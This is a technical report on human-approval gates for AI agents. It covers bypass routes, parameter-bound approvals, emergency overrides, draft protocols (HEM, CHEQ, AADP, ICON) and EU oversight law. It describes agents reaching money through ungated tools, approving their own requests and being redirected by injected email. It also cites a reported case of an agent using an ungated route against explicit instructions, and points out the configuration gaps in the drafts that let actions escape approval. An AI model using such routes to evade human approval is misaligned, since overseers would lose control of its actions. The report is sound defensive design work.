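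Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that the principle of complete mediation had "failed to thrive", although some of the other principles had become standard practice. The situation for agents is similar. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found several research systems that check tool calls before they run, but no standard that requires every call in every agent framework to pass an independent check.

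### Anderson's requirements for an approval gate

An approval gate must cover every route to the effect it controls. If a company puts a gate on its payment tool but a second tool can also move money, an agent can bypass approval by using the second tool. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore ties approval to what an action does, such as sending information outside the organisation, rather than to the name of a tool. The gate must also cover recovery. When a payment system restarts after a crash and processes unfinished payments, it should check that each one has been approved.

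*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a reported case in which an agent used an ungated route despite an explicit instruction not to.

To make the gate tamper-proof, the company must prevent the agent from changing the gate's rules, the list of approvers or the record of approvals. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that lets coding agents edit files in the user's project without approval. Writes elsewhere in the user's home directory always require approval, partly because they could change the agent's own permissions.

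The requirement that the mechanism be small strengthens the case for simple code with fixed rules. An assessor can fully examine a short program that compares a proposed payment with a stored approval. But if the program first asks a language model whether the payment needs approval, then by Anderson's reasoning the model becomes part of the mechanism, and nobody can test the model completely.

In Anderson's concept, the system has already identified each user. An approval gate likewise depends on a separate check that the person approving the payment is the finance manager.

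### One payment through the gate

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes to pay a $48,000 invoice, which is above the company's limit. The harness holds the call until the finance manager approves it. This approval controls the payment only if several further requirements are met.

The agent must not hold a credential that lets it make the payment without going through the gate. If it does, the money could leave without the manager seeing a request. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the gated ones. A stronger one is a network that lets the agent connect to the outside only through the gateway. The strongest is to keep the credentials in the gateway, which uses them only after authorising a call.

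The system that carries out the action can provide a second check. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes this for agents that manage cloud systems. In its design, the agent has no direct network route to the system it manages, and that system rejects forbidden changes even if they arrive with a stolen credential. The paper reports no measurements. The same reasoning applies to payments, where the company's payment system could reject any payment over the limit that lacks a valid approval.

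Surapani and colleagues explain that one check is rarely enough. Software close to the model has access to the task and the earlier steps, but a call may reach the payment system by another path. A check in the payment system is harder to bypass, but it may receive only a valid credential and an amount. The payment system therefore has to receive the approval in a form it can verify.

Approval must also apply to the exact parameters. If the manager agrees to pay $48,000 to a particular account but the software records only "payment approved", the same approval could cover a different amount or account. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids this by saving the complete call while it waits for approval and then running the saved copy. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) computes a hash, a short fingerprint of data, when it checks a high-risk request in advance, and lists a mismatch with that check as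 a reason to refuse.

The saved copy should include the account number. If it contains only the supplier's name and the payment system looks up the account later, someone could change the bank details between approval and payment. The parameters would still match, but the money would go to an account the manager never saw. The software should also accept each approval only once, or the agent could pay the same invoice twice.

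An approval should expire. The manager might approve the payment on Monday and learn on Wednesday that the goods never arrived. If the approval has no expiry date and nobody can withdraw it, the agent could still pay on Friday. A time limit alone is not enough, because a task can end before the approval expires. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user gives an agent an hour to query a database but cancels after 45 minutes. The system must refuse a query at minute 50.

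If the action changes, for example because the agent finds that the invoice total is really $49,500, the agent needs a new approval. The company may decide that a change to an internal note doesn't matter, but it should decide this in advance and not leave it to the agent. The manager can also change the request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer edit a call's parameters before approving it. The software should then run the edited version. Some of the 15 agent systems in the study also offer an "always allow" setting. This is convenient for harmless actions, but for payments it would authorise calls that the manager has never seen.

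The agent must not be able to approve its own request. If it can write to the approval record or use the manager's account, it can mark a request "approved" without any human decision. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat them. Here, the agent can only propose the payment and the manager can only release it. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking whether any authorisation depends on the model's output being truthful about its intent. They believe the answer is unsatisfactory for most deployments, though they offer no survey to support this.

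Sub-agents, which receive part of a task from another agent, must be subject to the same gate. If the purchasing agent passes the invoice to a payment agent with its own unrestricted access, a gate on the purchasing agent does not stop the payment. Surapani and colleagues require authority to stay the same or shrink each time one agent passes it to another. The payment agent could receive permission to pay this invoice once, but not a general power to pay suppliers.

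Existing systems may not reliably narrow authority between agents. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that did so in the three configurations they examined: an MCP server with a common authorisation protocol, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and an illustrative workflow across two organisations. They worked from documentation and did not test live systems, but their finding is a good reason to put a check in the payment system, where it applies to calls from every agent.

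Finally, silence or failure must block the payment. If the software treats a missed deadline as consent, every large payment will go through while the manager is on holiday. The same would happen during a crash if the harness passed on calls whenever it could not reach the approval service. Saltzer and Schroeder note that a mechanism that checks for permission tends to fail by refusing, which people notice quickly. One that checks for reasons to refuse tends to fail by allowing, which may go unnoticed. For example, an unpaid supplier would soon complain, but an overpaid one might not.

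### What the approver agrees to

A gate could meet all these requirements and still show the manager only the prompt "Allow this action?" Surapani and colleagues object that such a prompt hides what authority the manager is lending. They compare this to the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else.

The agent that acted on the fraudulent email in the earlier example was a confused deputy. An uninformative approval prompt can put the manager in the same position. The manager has the authority to release $48,000 but cannot see that the account number came from a stranger's email.

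Surapani and colleagues want the request to show the operation, the system it affects, its parameters, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced it and the limits of the task. The person should also be able to refuse, approve once, narrow the permission or edit the parameters. For the $48,000 payment, the most useful line might be "Account number changed two days ago after an email," because it would give the manager a reason to phone the supplier.

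They also argue that software should block some requests before a person sees them. In their invented example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send salary information to an outside address. The software blocks the salary lookup and the email because the task covers only reading the calendar and the request came from an untrusted source. It can do this without recognising the text as malicious. The user can then review the blocked request and decide whether to allow an exception.

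The gate blocks payments that nobody has approved, even when the prompt is badly worded. The objection is still right about many prompts, because a badly worded one doesn't give the manager grounds for a good decision. Better prompts can help, but longer requests take more time to read, and it is difficult to show which sources influenced a request. Surapani and colleagues list tracking untrusted information through a model's summaries and memory as an open research problem.

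### The cost of waiting

Software checks add some delay. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a detailed check of an agent's authority may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with microseconds for a firewall. At 200 milliseconds each, checking all 1,000 of the purchasing agent's daily actions would take just over three minutes. The delay could matter for an agent that makes thousands of calls an hour, but the purchasing company will usually wait much longer for a person to respond.

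The agent can process other invoices in the meantime, and in *Agent-First Tool API* the system notifies it when the decision arrives.

A long wait makes it harder to choose an expiry time. If approvals last ten minutes, the manager may have to approve the same payment twice because the bank's system was briefly unavailable. If they last a month, the manager's information may be out of date. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking for approval too often leads to fatigue and broad "remember my approval" settings. The company could let approvals last a day but cancel them immediately if the invoice or bank details change.

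When the manager is away, the request should go to a deputy who has the same authority and passes the same identity check. If nobody is available, the payment remains a draft. *OpenPort Protocol* uses drafts like this when an agent requests an action it is not allowed to execute automatically.

An approval step can also block legitimate actions, and Surapani and colleagues say that studies almost always omit the rate of these false denials. A company that uses an approval step for payments should count the valid payments it delays or refuses, as well as the bad ones it stops.

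### Emergencies and overrides

Blocking an action can sometimes cause harm. Suppose an electricity supplier will cut off the company's cold store tonight unless it receives an overdue payment, and neither the manager nor the deputy can be reached. A gate that fails closed prevents a wrong payment, but the food spoils. Hospitals face a more serious problem when they need a patient's records and the patient cannot consent. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a special procedure in which the system verifies evidence of the emergency and uses it to determine how much of the record to disclose.

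The company can avoid some emergencies by not requiring approval for protective actions. If the agent suspects fraud, it should be able to suspend a payment without approval, because a person can release the payment later.

For the remaining cases, the company needs an authorised override, often called "break-glass" access after the glass on a fire alarm. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates a related idea with an alarmed emergency exit that outsiders cannot enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency.

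*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a system that blocks actions when its checks fail but lets people override a block through a separate emergency path. An authorised operator signs a request, and the software verifies the signature and checks that the emergency policy permits the action. Each override triggers an alert and leaves a permanent record. The agent has no access to the emergency credentials.

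*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues against emergency accounts with permanent high-level access, because an attacker can use them too. It recommends accounts that can only request temporary access, with approval from several people. This protects better against theft, but it could fail in the cold-store case, where nobody was available to approve. The company could keep two people on call, or let one person release payments up to a fixed amount.

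An override and a bypass can both move the money without the usual approval, but they differ in the following ways.

| | Authorised override | Bypassable approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A named person with emergency authority | No authorised person has to decide |
| What can go through | Only actions that the emergency policy permits | Whatever the unguarded route allows |
| Can the agent use it alone? | No | Yes |
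| What others learn | An alert goes out at once, and a permanent record remains | There may be only an ordinary log entry, or none |

An emergency override is compatible with complete mediation because the software still checks the action, but against different rules. By Anderson's reasoning, the override is part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and simple enough to test.

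A well-designed override can still become a bypass if someone stores the emergency credential where the agent can use it, or if the temporary access never ends. Staff may also start using the override for routine payments because the normal approval step is too slow. The company should review every override the next working day, and if most were not emergencies, it should find more approvers or raise the payment limit.

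## How do draft internet protocols specify a human decision?

Several engineers have tried to write approval gates into internet protocols, so that software from different makers can request a human decision and act on it in the same way. Their proposals, like Zagarella's on graded assurance, are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and the IETF does not endorse. A draft expires after six months at most unless a new version replaces it. Some are labeled "Standards Track", which means only that the author hopes the draft will become a standard.

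### How HEM pauses an agent

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes the most detailed of these protocols. Version 07 was published on 5 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. HEM's enforcement point is a component outside the agent called the GEC. The agent sends the GEC a request for each proposed change, and the GEC checks the request against rules written in Cedar, the policy language used in AWS's refund example.

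Ten conditions make the GEC stop and ask a person. A Cedar rule can require a decision, as the purchasing company would want for payments over its limit. The agent can request one because it is unsure. The GEC must also ask when:

- the agent's work crosses a threshold the company has set;
- the wider task, or "mission", is no longer active;
- the laws of two jurisdictions conflict;
- the agent comes across evidence of extreme harm or of a legal violation;
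- a resource budget looks too small, is running low or has run out.

For harm, legal violations and budgets, the GEC may not wait for the agent to express doubt. This matters because an agent can be confident and wrong.

If the purchasing agent proposes the $48,000 payment, the GEC puts the session into a pending state and rejects every further change the agent requests in it, without consulting the Cedar rules. The agent can still read records and plan. Its authority in a session covers one record, so it could apparently keep processing other invoices in other sessions. If the company cancels the wider task while the payment waits, the GEC ends the session and rejects any approval that arrives later.

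The GEC sends its request to the first person on an ordered list of named approvers. The agent cannot see this list. If the request does not get through, the GEC tries the next person at once. If the first person receives it but does not answer in time, the GEC must notify the next person within 30 seconds. The company decides how long each person has to answer, with a minimum of 60 seconds.

An approver can choose among six decisions.

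| Decision | Effect on the $48,000 payment |
|---|---|
| Approve | The payment goes ahead if the Cedar rules also permit it |
| Approve with constraints | The payment goes ahead under extra conditions, such as using only the account already on file |
| Redirect | The agent takes a different action, such as sending the invoice back for checking |
| Terminate | The session ends and the agent loses its authority for it |
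| Defer | The approver gets more time, but only once |
| Approve with payment | Not available here, because it gives an agent more resources when its own budget runs short |

Approval does not override the Cedar rules, so a manager who approves a forbidden payment cannot release it.

The list lacks an ordinary refusal. A finance manager who wants to reject the payment must redirect the agent or terminate the session, and termination requires a written safety reason. Sato provides a "deny" decision for requests that ask the approver to clarify or confirm an action. However, he leaves it out of the list of decision types that he wants the internet's registry of protocol terms to record, and its status still needs confirmation, according to a note in the draft. A protocol for human oversight should let the approver refuse any request without having to redirect the agent or end the session.

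Approvers sign their decisions with their own keys. The signature covers the identity of the request and the approver, the type of decision and the time, but not the amount, the account or any conditions the manager adds. The original request describes the action, so Sato tells anyone relying on an approval to check the GEC's signature on that request too. But the request's required fields describe the action in a text field, with no separate fields for the amount and account number, so two products could both follow the draft and record different details. Another draft, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), avoids this by having the approver sign the exact context of the action.

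### When nobody answers

The company must choose in advance what happens when an approver runs out of time. The GEC can try the next person, suspend the record until someone restores it manually, end the session, or approve the action automatically. Once everyone on the list has run out of time, the GEC can only suspend the record or end the session, and it suspends the record by default.

Automatic approval lets work resume without a human decision. The Sato draft requires that the Cedar rules permit the action, that the company has not designated the action as high-value, and that no Cedar rule triggered the request. Reviews of medical, aviation and nuclear actions require an actual approval, and a request for someone's consent to use their data counts as refused if nobody replies. The draft expressly allows automatic approval for thresholds that exist only to notify someone. It neither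 allows nor forbids automatic approval for some other triggers, such as the agent's own uncertainty.

The rule for an exhausted list does not close this gap, because automatic approval can take effect when one approver's time runs out. If the first approver misses a 60-second deadline, the GEC could approve the action without contacting the deputy.

An agent cannot skip the HEM pause, but whoever configures the GEC can set some pauses to end without a human decision. That setting makes the gate a bypassable approval, although Sato calls HEM non-bypassable: "An agent cannot opt out; an application cannot suppress it." The draft's summary is therefore wrong to describe a ban on changes that lasts until a human decision arrives.

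Automatic approval is still reasonable for some actions. If the agent's spending on stationery passes a threshold, the company may want to give a manager ten minutes to object and then let the agent continue. The manager is then monitoring the agent with the power to stop it, and the log records which outcome the GEC applied. The $48,000 payment won't be approved automatically as long as a Cedar rule triggers the request, but it might be if the company relied on the agent to express doubt about large payments.

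The "non-bypassable" claim is also weaker at the lowest of HEM's three conformance levels, where Sato describes the protection against suppressing information or a required review as "probabilistic". The protection depends on the system's architecture at the middle level and on hardware at the top level. A buyer would need to know a product's level before relying on the claim.

HEM is far from ready for use as a standard. It depends on seven other unfinished drafts that Sato wrote, and version 05 was missing all the rules on timeouts, which he restored in version 06.

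### The fatigue rule and the readiness score

HEM also tries to detect approvers who have stopped paying attention. The GEC calculates a readiness score for the approver before accepting each approval. With Sato's default weights, the formula is:

R = 0.25L + 0.20V + 0.20W + 0.20D + 0.15E

Each input runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. L falls as the approver answers faster than usual, reaching 0 at three seconds per decision. V falls as the approver repeats the same decision, reaching 0 after ten in a row. W is the share of recommended written reasons that the approver supplied. D falls as the session gets longer, and E falls with signs of emotional strain, such as erratic response times.

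The fatigue rule applies when R drops below 0.40 and there is at least one other warning sign, such as three approvals in a row that each took under ten seconds. The GEC then refuses approvals from that person for 30 minutes by default, and the company must have a second approver who can take over.

Suppose the finance manager approves ten payments in a row early in the morning, spending under three seconds on each. L and V are 0, while D and E are 1, so R is 0.35 plus 0.20W. W should be 1 if the manager supplied every recommended reason and 0 if the manager supplied none. The draft recommends written reasons only for approvals with constraints. None of these approvals had constraints, so no reasons were recommended and both conditions hold. The manager must rest if the software sets W to 0, which makes R 0.35, but can carry on if it sets W to 1, which makes R 0.55.

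Another problem is that a safeguard in the draft could keep a tired approver from resting. A faulty or compromised agent could send so many requests that it forces an approver to rest. The GEC must therefore raise an alert instead of making the approver rest if more than 40% of the requests behind a low score came from one agent session in the last 15 minutes. Sato illustrates the fatigue rule with a procurement agent that sends 47 requests in 90 minutes, after which the approver has to rest. If those requests came from one session, the safeguard would cancel that rest. The same could happen at a company with a single busy agent.

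Sato reports no data to support the weights or thresholds. Speed is an imperfect sign of inattention. A manager may approve ten routine orders quickly and correctly, while one who waits 30 seconds before each click without reading would keep a high L. The rule could still catch the most obvious rubber-stamping, but it involves monitoring staff, and its privacy terms conflict. The GEC must delete the data behind the score at the end of the day unless the approver consents to longer storage, but it must also log each score and its components, and companies should keep that log for at least 14 months.

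### CHEQ puts the decision with the server

Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) propose CHEQ, a simpler protocol in which a user confirms an agent's action outside the agent. Their draft expired on 22 April 2026, and they have not replaced it.

According to CHEQ's own text, the agent never chooses whether to ask for confirmation, although Sato calls CHEQ's confirmation "agent-elected" when contrasting it with HEM. The agent calls a service, such as an airline's booking system. The service recognises that the caller is an agent and checks a policy that the user or the service set in advance, such as requiring confirmation for flights over $100. If the policy requires confirmation, the service holds the booking and returns a set of links. The user follows one to a confirmation server, logs in, and sees the flight, date and price. The booking proceeds only if the user accepts.

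Sato is also right that CHEQ differs in offering only acceptance or rejection and in not freezing the rest of the agent's session while the user decides.

The server's policy works only if the server can detect that an agent is calling. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest recognising agents by their client ID, network address or service account. An agent using an employee's ordinary account might be mistaken for the employee, and its payment would then go through unconfirmed. The purchasing company could avoid this by requiring confirmation of every payment over its limit, whoever requests it. The protocol also accepts a login as proof that whoever confirms a payment is human, so the agent must not have access to the manager's login.

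CHEQ is stronger than HEM on what the signatures cover. The service signs an object that contains the operation and its actual parameters, and the confirmation server adds a second signature once the user accepts. If the amount or account were changed later, the object would no longer match the signatures. However, the user does not sign anything. *counter-sign* (2026), another individual draft, warns that in many designs the service that requests an approval can also fabricate it. This could happen under CHEQ when a company runs its own confirmation server, an arrangement that Rosenberg and colleagues expect to be common.

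CHEQ can also keep sensitive details away from the model. To transfer money, the agent would call a "transfer funds" tool without an amount or an account number, and the user would enter both on the bank's page. If an email gave the agent a false account number, that number would reach the bank only if the user typed it in. The service does not create the signed object in this mode, so the company gives up that evidence in exchange for privacy.

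Much of the protocol is still unwritten. Rosenberg and colleagues want confirmations that agents cannot reuse, but they left the detailed specification "to be filled in". They also set no time limit for the user's decision.

### AADP checks an approval again before use

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) requires the software to check an approved action again before carrying it out, in case the approval is outdated. Version 01 came out on 20 August 2026 and expires on 21 February 2027.

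AADP divides the work between an enforcement point, which carries out actions, and a decision point, which holds the company's rules, budgets and approvals. The $48,000 payment would go through these steps:

1. The enforcement point sends the proposed payment to the decision point, which replies that a person must approve it first.
2. The manager approves it before a deadline. If the manager does not reply, the request expires.
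3. The enforcement point asks again and cites the approval. The decision point repeats its checks, so an emergency stop or a budget spent in the meantime still blocks the payment.
4. The decision point grants a permit, which can have its own time limit, and marks the approval as used.
5. The enforcement point makes the payment and reports the outcome.

The decision point must check parameters against the rules before asking a person, so the manager never has to review a payment that the company already forbids. A budget can cover several tools, so an agent cannot exceed a payment budget by switching to a second payment tool. If the enforcement point crashes and cannot determine whether a payment went out, it must not send the payment again, so that one approval does not lead to two payments.

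Saha does not define some important terms precisely. An approval must match an "equivalent" action, but the draft does not specify whether a new account number makes a payment different. Saha also promises that "an irreversible action is never executed autonomously", but the rule meant to ensure this covers only one of the two tiers in which an agent can act automatically. The other tier allows automatic actions within a budget and does not require them to be reversible. Contrary to the promise, the agent could therefore make small payments without approval even if the bank could not recover them, although the company may want to allow this.

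A payment could also be released when the enforcement point cannot reach the decision point. Saha recommends blocking actions in that case, but lets a company carry them out instead, as long as this is not the default. With that setting, a network outage could release the $48,000 without any decision. This is worse than HEM's automatic approval, which at least requires a check against the Cedar rules. The setting also conflicts with Saha's requirement that an enforcement point never perform a governed action without a permit.

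AADP assumes that enforcement points are honest and that no tool can act without going through one. Saha tells companies to verify the second assumption because the protocol cannot detect actions that bypass the enforcement points. Permits in the current version are unsigned, so Saha requires a secure connection between the two components and plans to add signed permits that specify the exact action.

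### What ICON would add

HEM, CHEQ and AADP mostly concern actions that software has already flagged for a decision. A person may instead notice a problem and want to step in. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers this need for agents that manage communications networks. The draft, known as the ICON problem statement, came out in July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. It lists gaps that future protocols should fill but does not define a protocol.

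Network operators can already stop an agent by ending its process or revoking its credentials, but this may lose the agent's progress and cannot block just one type of action. Wu and colleagues want options between letting an agent run and stopping it, such as redirecting it, narrowing what it may do, suspending one task or returning it to an earlier state. Some toolkits can pause an agent for human input, but each does so differently, and an outside supervisor may have no access to the pause feature. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for a standard interface through which an authorised person can intervene and receive a guaranteed response.

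Monitoring has a similar gap. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, has no way to mark a step as high-risk, suspended and awaiting human approval. A supervisor watching the purchasing agent might see that a payment has stopped but not that it is waiting for the manager's approval.

Sato says that HEM directly addresses ICON's call for intervention, but HEM does so only in part, because none of its ten triggers is a person's own wish to pause the agent. Someone could instead suspend the agent's wider mission, or the company could define an extra trigger. AADP has an emergency stop that a person can use at any time, but it applies to every action, so it lacks the finer control that Wu and colleagues want.

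### The four drafts compared

| | HEM | CHEQ | AADP | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Version 07, expires 5 March 2027 | Version 00, expired 22 April 2026 | Version 01, expires 21 February 2027 | Version 00, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Who triggers review? | The GEC, sometimes at the agent's request | The service the agent calls | The decision point | Not specified |
| Who enforces it? | The GEC | The service | The enforcement point | Not specified |
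| What is signed? | The request by the GEC, and the decision by the approver | The action and its parameters, by the service and the confirmation server | Nothing yet | Not specified |
| What happens if nobody answers? | The next person, suspension, termination or, in some cases, automatic approval | Not specified | The request expires | Not specified |
| Are there conformance tests? | No, only numbered requirements | No | No shared tests, but the reference software has its own | No |

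AADP is the furthest along in testing. Saha reports that the reference software for the decision point has tests for the protocol's main rules. He also names an experimental enforcement point that breaks those rules by reporting an outcome before the action happens. Nobody appears to have published tests that an independent assessor could run on products from different makers.

The purchasing company's software could follow HEM or AADP and still let a payment above the company's limit take effect without a recorded decision by an authorised person, because both drafts allow settings that permit this. To prevent it with HEM, the company would need a Cedar rule that sends every such payment for review. With AADP, it would need a rule that requires approval of these payments, and it would have to block them whenever the decision point is unavailable. In both cases, the company's own payment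 system would also have to reject payments that arrive by any other route.

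## What do European and ISO standards accept as human oversight?

HEM and AADP both let a company choose settings that allow large payments without a human decision. A law or an official standard could forbid those settings. The first place to look for such a rule in the European Union is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk under the Act. The Act gives the word "agent" no legal meaning and classifies many systems as high-risk by their use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk.

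Suppose the company also buys a recruitment agent that reads CVs, ranks the candidates, invites some to interviews and emails rejections to the others. Article 14 would cover this agent.

### What Article 14 requires

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The provider is the business that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The company that uses the recruitment agent is the deployer. If it had built the agent for itself, it would be both provider and deployer. The maker of the language model inside the agent has separate duties.

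Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, a list that does not include financial loss. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a 2026 draft from one of the European standards bodies, similarly counts damage to property as harm only when it can injure someone's health or interfere with fundamental rights. A company that pays $48,000 to a fraudster may therefore have suffered no harm under that definition.

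The people who oversee the system must have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples below apply them to the recruitment agent.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | The recruiter knows that the agent handles foreign qualifications badly, and notices when it rejects everyone who has one |
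| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The recruiter knows that people tend to accept a ranking without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter can see why a candidate ranked 40th |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter moves a rejected candidate back to the interview list |
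| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The recruiter halts the agent, and no more emails go out |

None of these lets a person approve an action before it takes effect. A provider could sell an agent that sends rejections immediately but gives the recruiter a dashboard, a way to restore candidates and a stop button. The recruiter could do everything in the table, but a rejected candidate might accept another job before anyone reversed the decision. Whether people could "effectively" oversee this agent would depend on the provider's risk assessment and on whether the authorities accepted that assessment.

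Other laws may require more human oversight. For recruitment agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

Article 14 requires some classification, because oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This classification applies to the system as a whole, so the provider of a hiring system does not have to distinguish between actions such as reading a CV and rejecting an applicant.

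### Built-in measures and measures left to the deployer

A provider can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider must identify all of these measures before the system goes on the market.

For the recruitment agent, a built-in measure could be an approval gate that holds every rejection until a recruiter confirms it. A deployer measure could be an instruction to check the list of rejections each morning before the agent sends them. If the agent can send the emails without that check, the instruction does not prevent unchecked rejections from going out.

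The deployer has its own duties under Article 26, which VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) summarises. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people with the training and authority to oversee the system, and suspend its use if risks arise.

Article 14 does not require providers to build in constraints the system cannot override. Such a rule would come close to requiring an enforcement point. VDE, a German technology association that also sells advice on AI regulation, writes that providers must build in these constraints, but the idea comes from Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, which calls for them only "where appropriate". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties.

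### The exception for biometric identification

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The oversight measures must ensure that the deployer does not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

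This is an approval requirement for a particular kind of decision. It specifies the result, that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match, but lets the provider choose how to achieve it. A system that displayed a confirmation window but also sent unconfirmed matches straight to security guards would not meet the requirement.

### When the duties apply

Article 14 does not yet apply to the recruitment agent. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but lawmakers postponed it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the recruitment agent, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

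*Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers*, an opinion piece in Social Europe, also objects that the Omnibus removed the Machinery Regulation from one of the Act's lists of product laws, even though AI increasingly performs safety functions in machines.

### The Spanish supervisor's interpretation

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a detailed, non-binding guide to Article 14. The guide predates the Omnibus, and AESIA plans to update it.

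AESIA holds that a person is always ultimately responsible for the system and makes the critical decisions. It distinguishes two levels of oversight: human in the loop, where a person intervenes before every action, and human on the loop, where the system acts alone and a person can reverse the action later. Other writers use "on the loop" for monitoring an agent while it runs, so the term alone does not establish whether a person can intervene during the run or only afterward.

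For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, even when there are many actions to check. It advises against relying on later reversal because damage to fundamental rights can be hard to undo. This guidance goes further than the wording of Article 14. An agent that sent rejections immediately and let a recruiter reinstate candidates afterwards would not follow it.

At either level, AESIA asks for a way to deactivate the system immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it. The system must also record the action it proposed or carried out and the one the responsible person finally took. An auditor could use these records to calculate how often people changed the system's decisions.

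In one of AESIA's examples, an insulin pump system proposes the next dose, a doctor validates or adjusts it, and the patient then refills the pump with that amount. This correctly puts the doctor's decision before the dose, but AESIA does not require the pump to block a dose that no doctor has validated, or the provider to look for other ways a dose could reach the patient. Whether anyone can bypass the doctor therefore depends on the provider's design and the patient's behaviour.

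The deployer also chooses the level of oversight, and the provider must supply the technical means for whichever level the deployer needs. A provider could therefore sell an agent with an excellent approval gate that some customers never switch on.

The guide is also hard to apply to agents, which can take many steps to reach one decision. In AESIA's two examples, an insulin pump proposes one dose at a time and a system for awarding social aid proposes one amount per family. The recruitment agent might make 30 tool calls before it rejects someone. If each call counts as an action, a recruiter must approve every CV the agent opens. Counting only the rejection would avoid this, but someone must first identify the calls that can reject a candidate. AESIA admits that intervening in every action is often impossible at high volume, but it offers no method for deciding which of an agent's actions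 need intervention.

The guide is more practical about automation bias. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, to test whether the overseer notices. The provider would supply this mode for test environments only, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real error. The deployer would use it before release and in training.

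### How oversight got its own European draft

AESIA wrote its guide while waiting for harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited such standards in its Official Journal, companies that follow them are presumed to conform with the Act. CEN and its partner CENELEC originally planned to cover oversight together with logging and transparency. ISS (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, lists all three topics in Part 1 of EN 18229, a planned framework for trustworthy AI.

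This was still the plan at the start of 2026. The working group discussed the last objections to the joint draft in January and then sent it to the European Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). On 11 March, however, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) recorded a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. Transparency later became a separate part, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now lists Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight. These public records do not explain the split.

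Older advice can therefore send readers to the wrong document. AESIA and VDE both refer to the draft European standard (prEN) 18229-1 for human oversight, but that draft now covers only logging. The oversight draft is prEN 18229-3.

The German standards institute, DIN, published prEN 18229-3 on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). CEN has not announced the result of the enquiry, so the draft could still change substantially.

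In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set a target of making the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). To save time, they allowed drafts to skip the final formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

A negative vote would delay the draft but might not end it. The draft standard on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026, with 1,288 comments, but Portail Qualité now lists it as published. The logging part, which went to enquiry in May, is listed in the catalogue for publication on 30 May 2027. If the oversight part takes as long, it will be published around August 2027, leaving providers of recruitment agents about four months to apply it before Article 14 takes effect for them.

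### What the public parts of prEN 18229-3 show

The draft contains requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Reading its clauses costs at least €105.20, but DIN has published the contents page.

The headings name three categories of oversight measures:

- retrospective review
- intervention triggered by an alert
- continuous monitoring

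The draft's headings include review and monitoring, but none is specifically for approval before an action. A clause under one of these headings could still require approval in some circumstances.

Several of the draft's headings concern problems that agents make worse: how quickly people must react, what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". The draft also has sections on testing for automation bias and on functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state. Another heading, on measures left to the deployer, refers to limits on residual risk. These limits could be important for the recruitment agent, since strict ones might stop the provider from leaving the whole approval process to its customer, but the heading does not show how strict they are.

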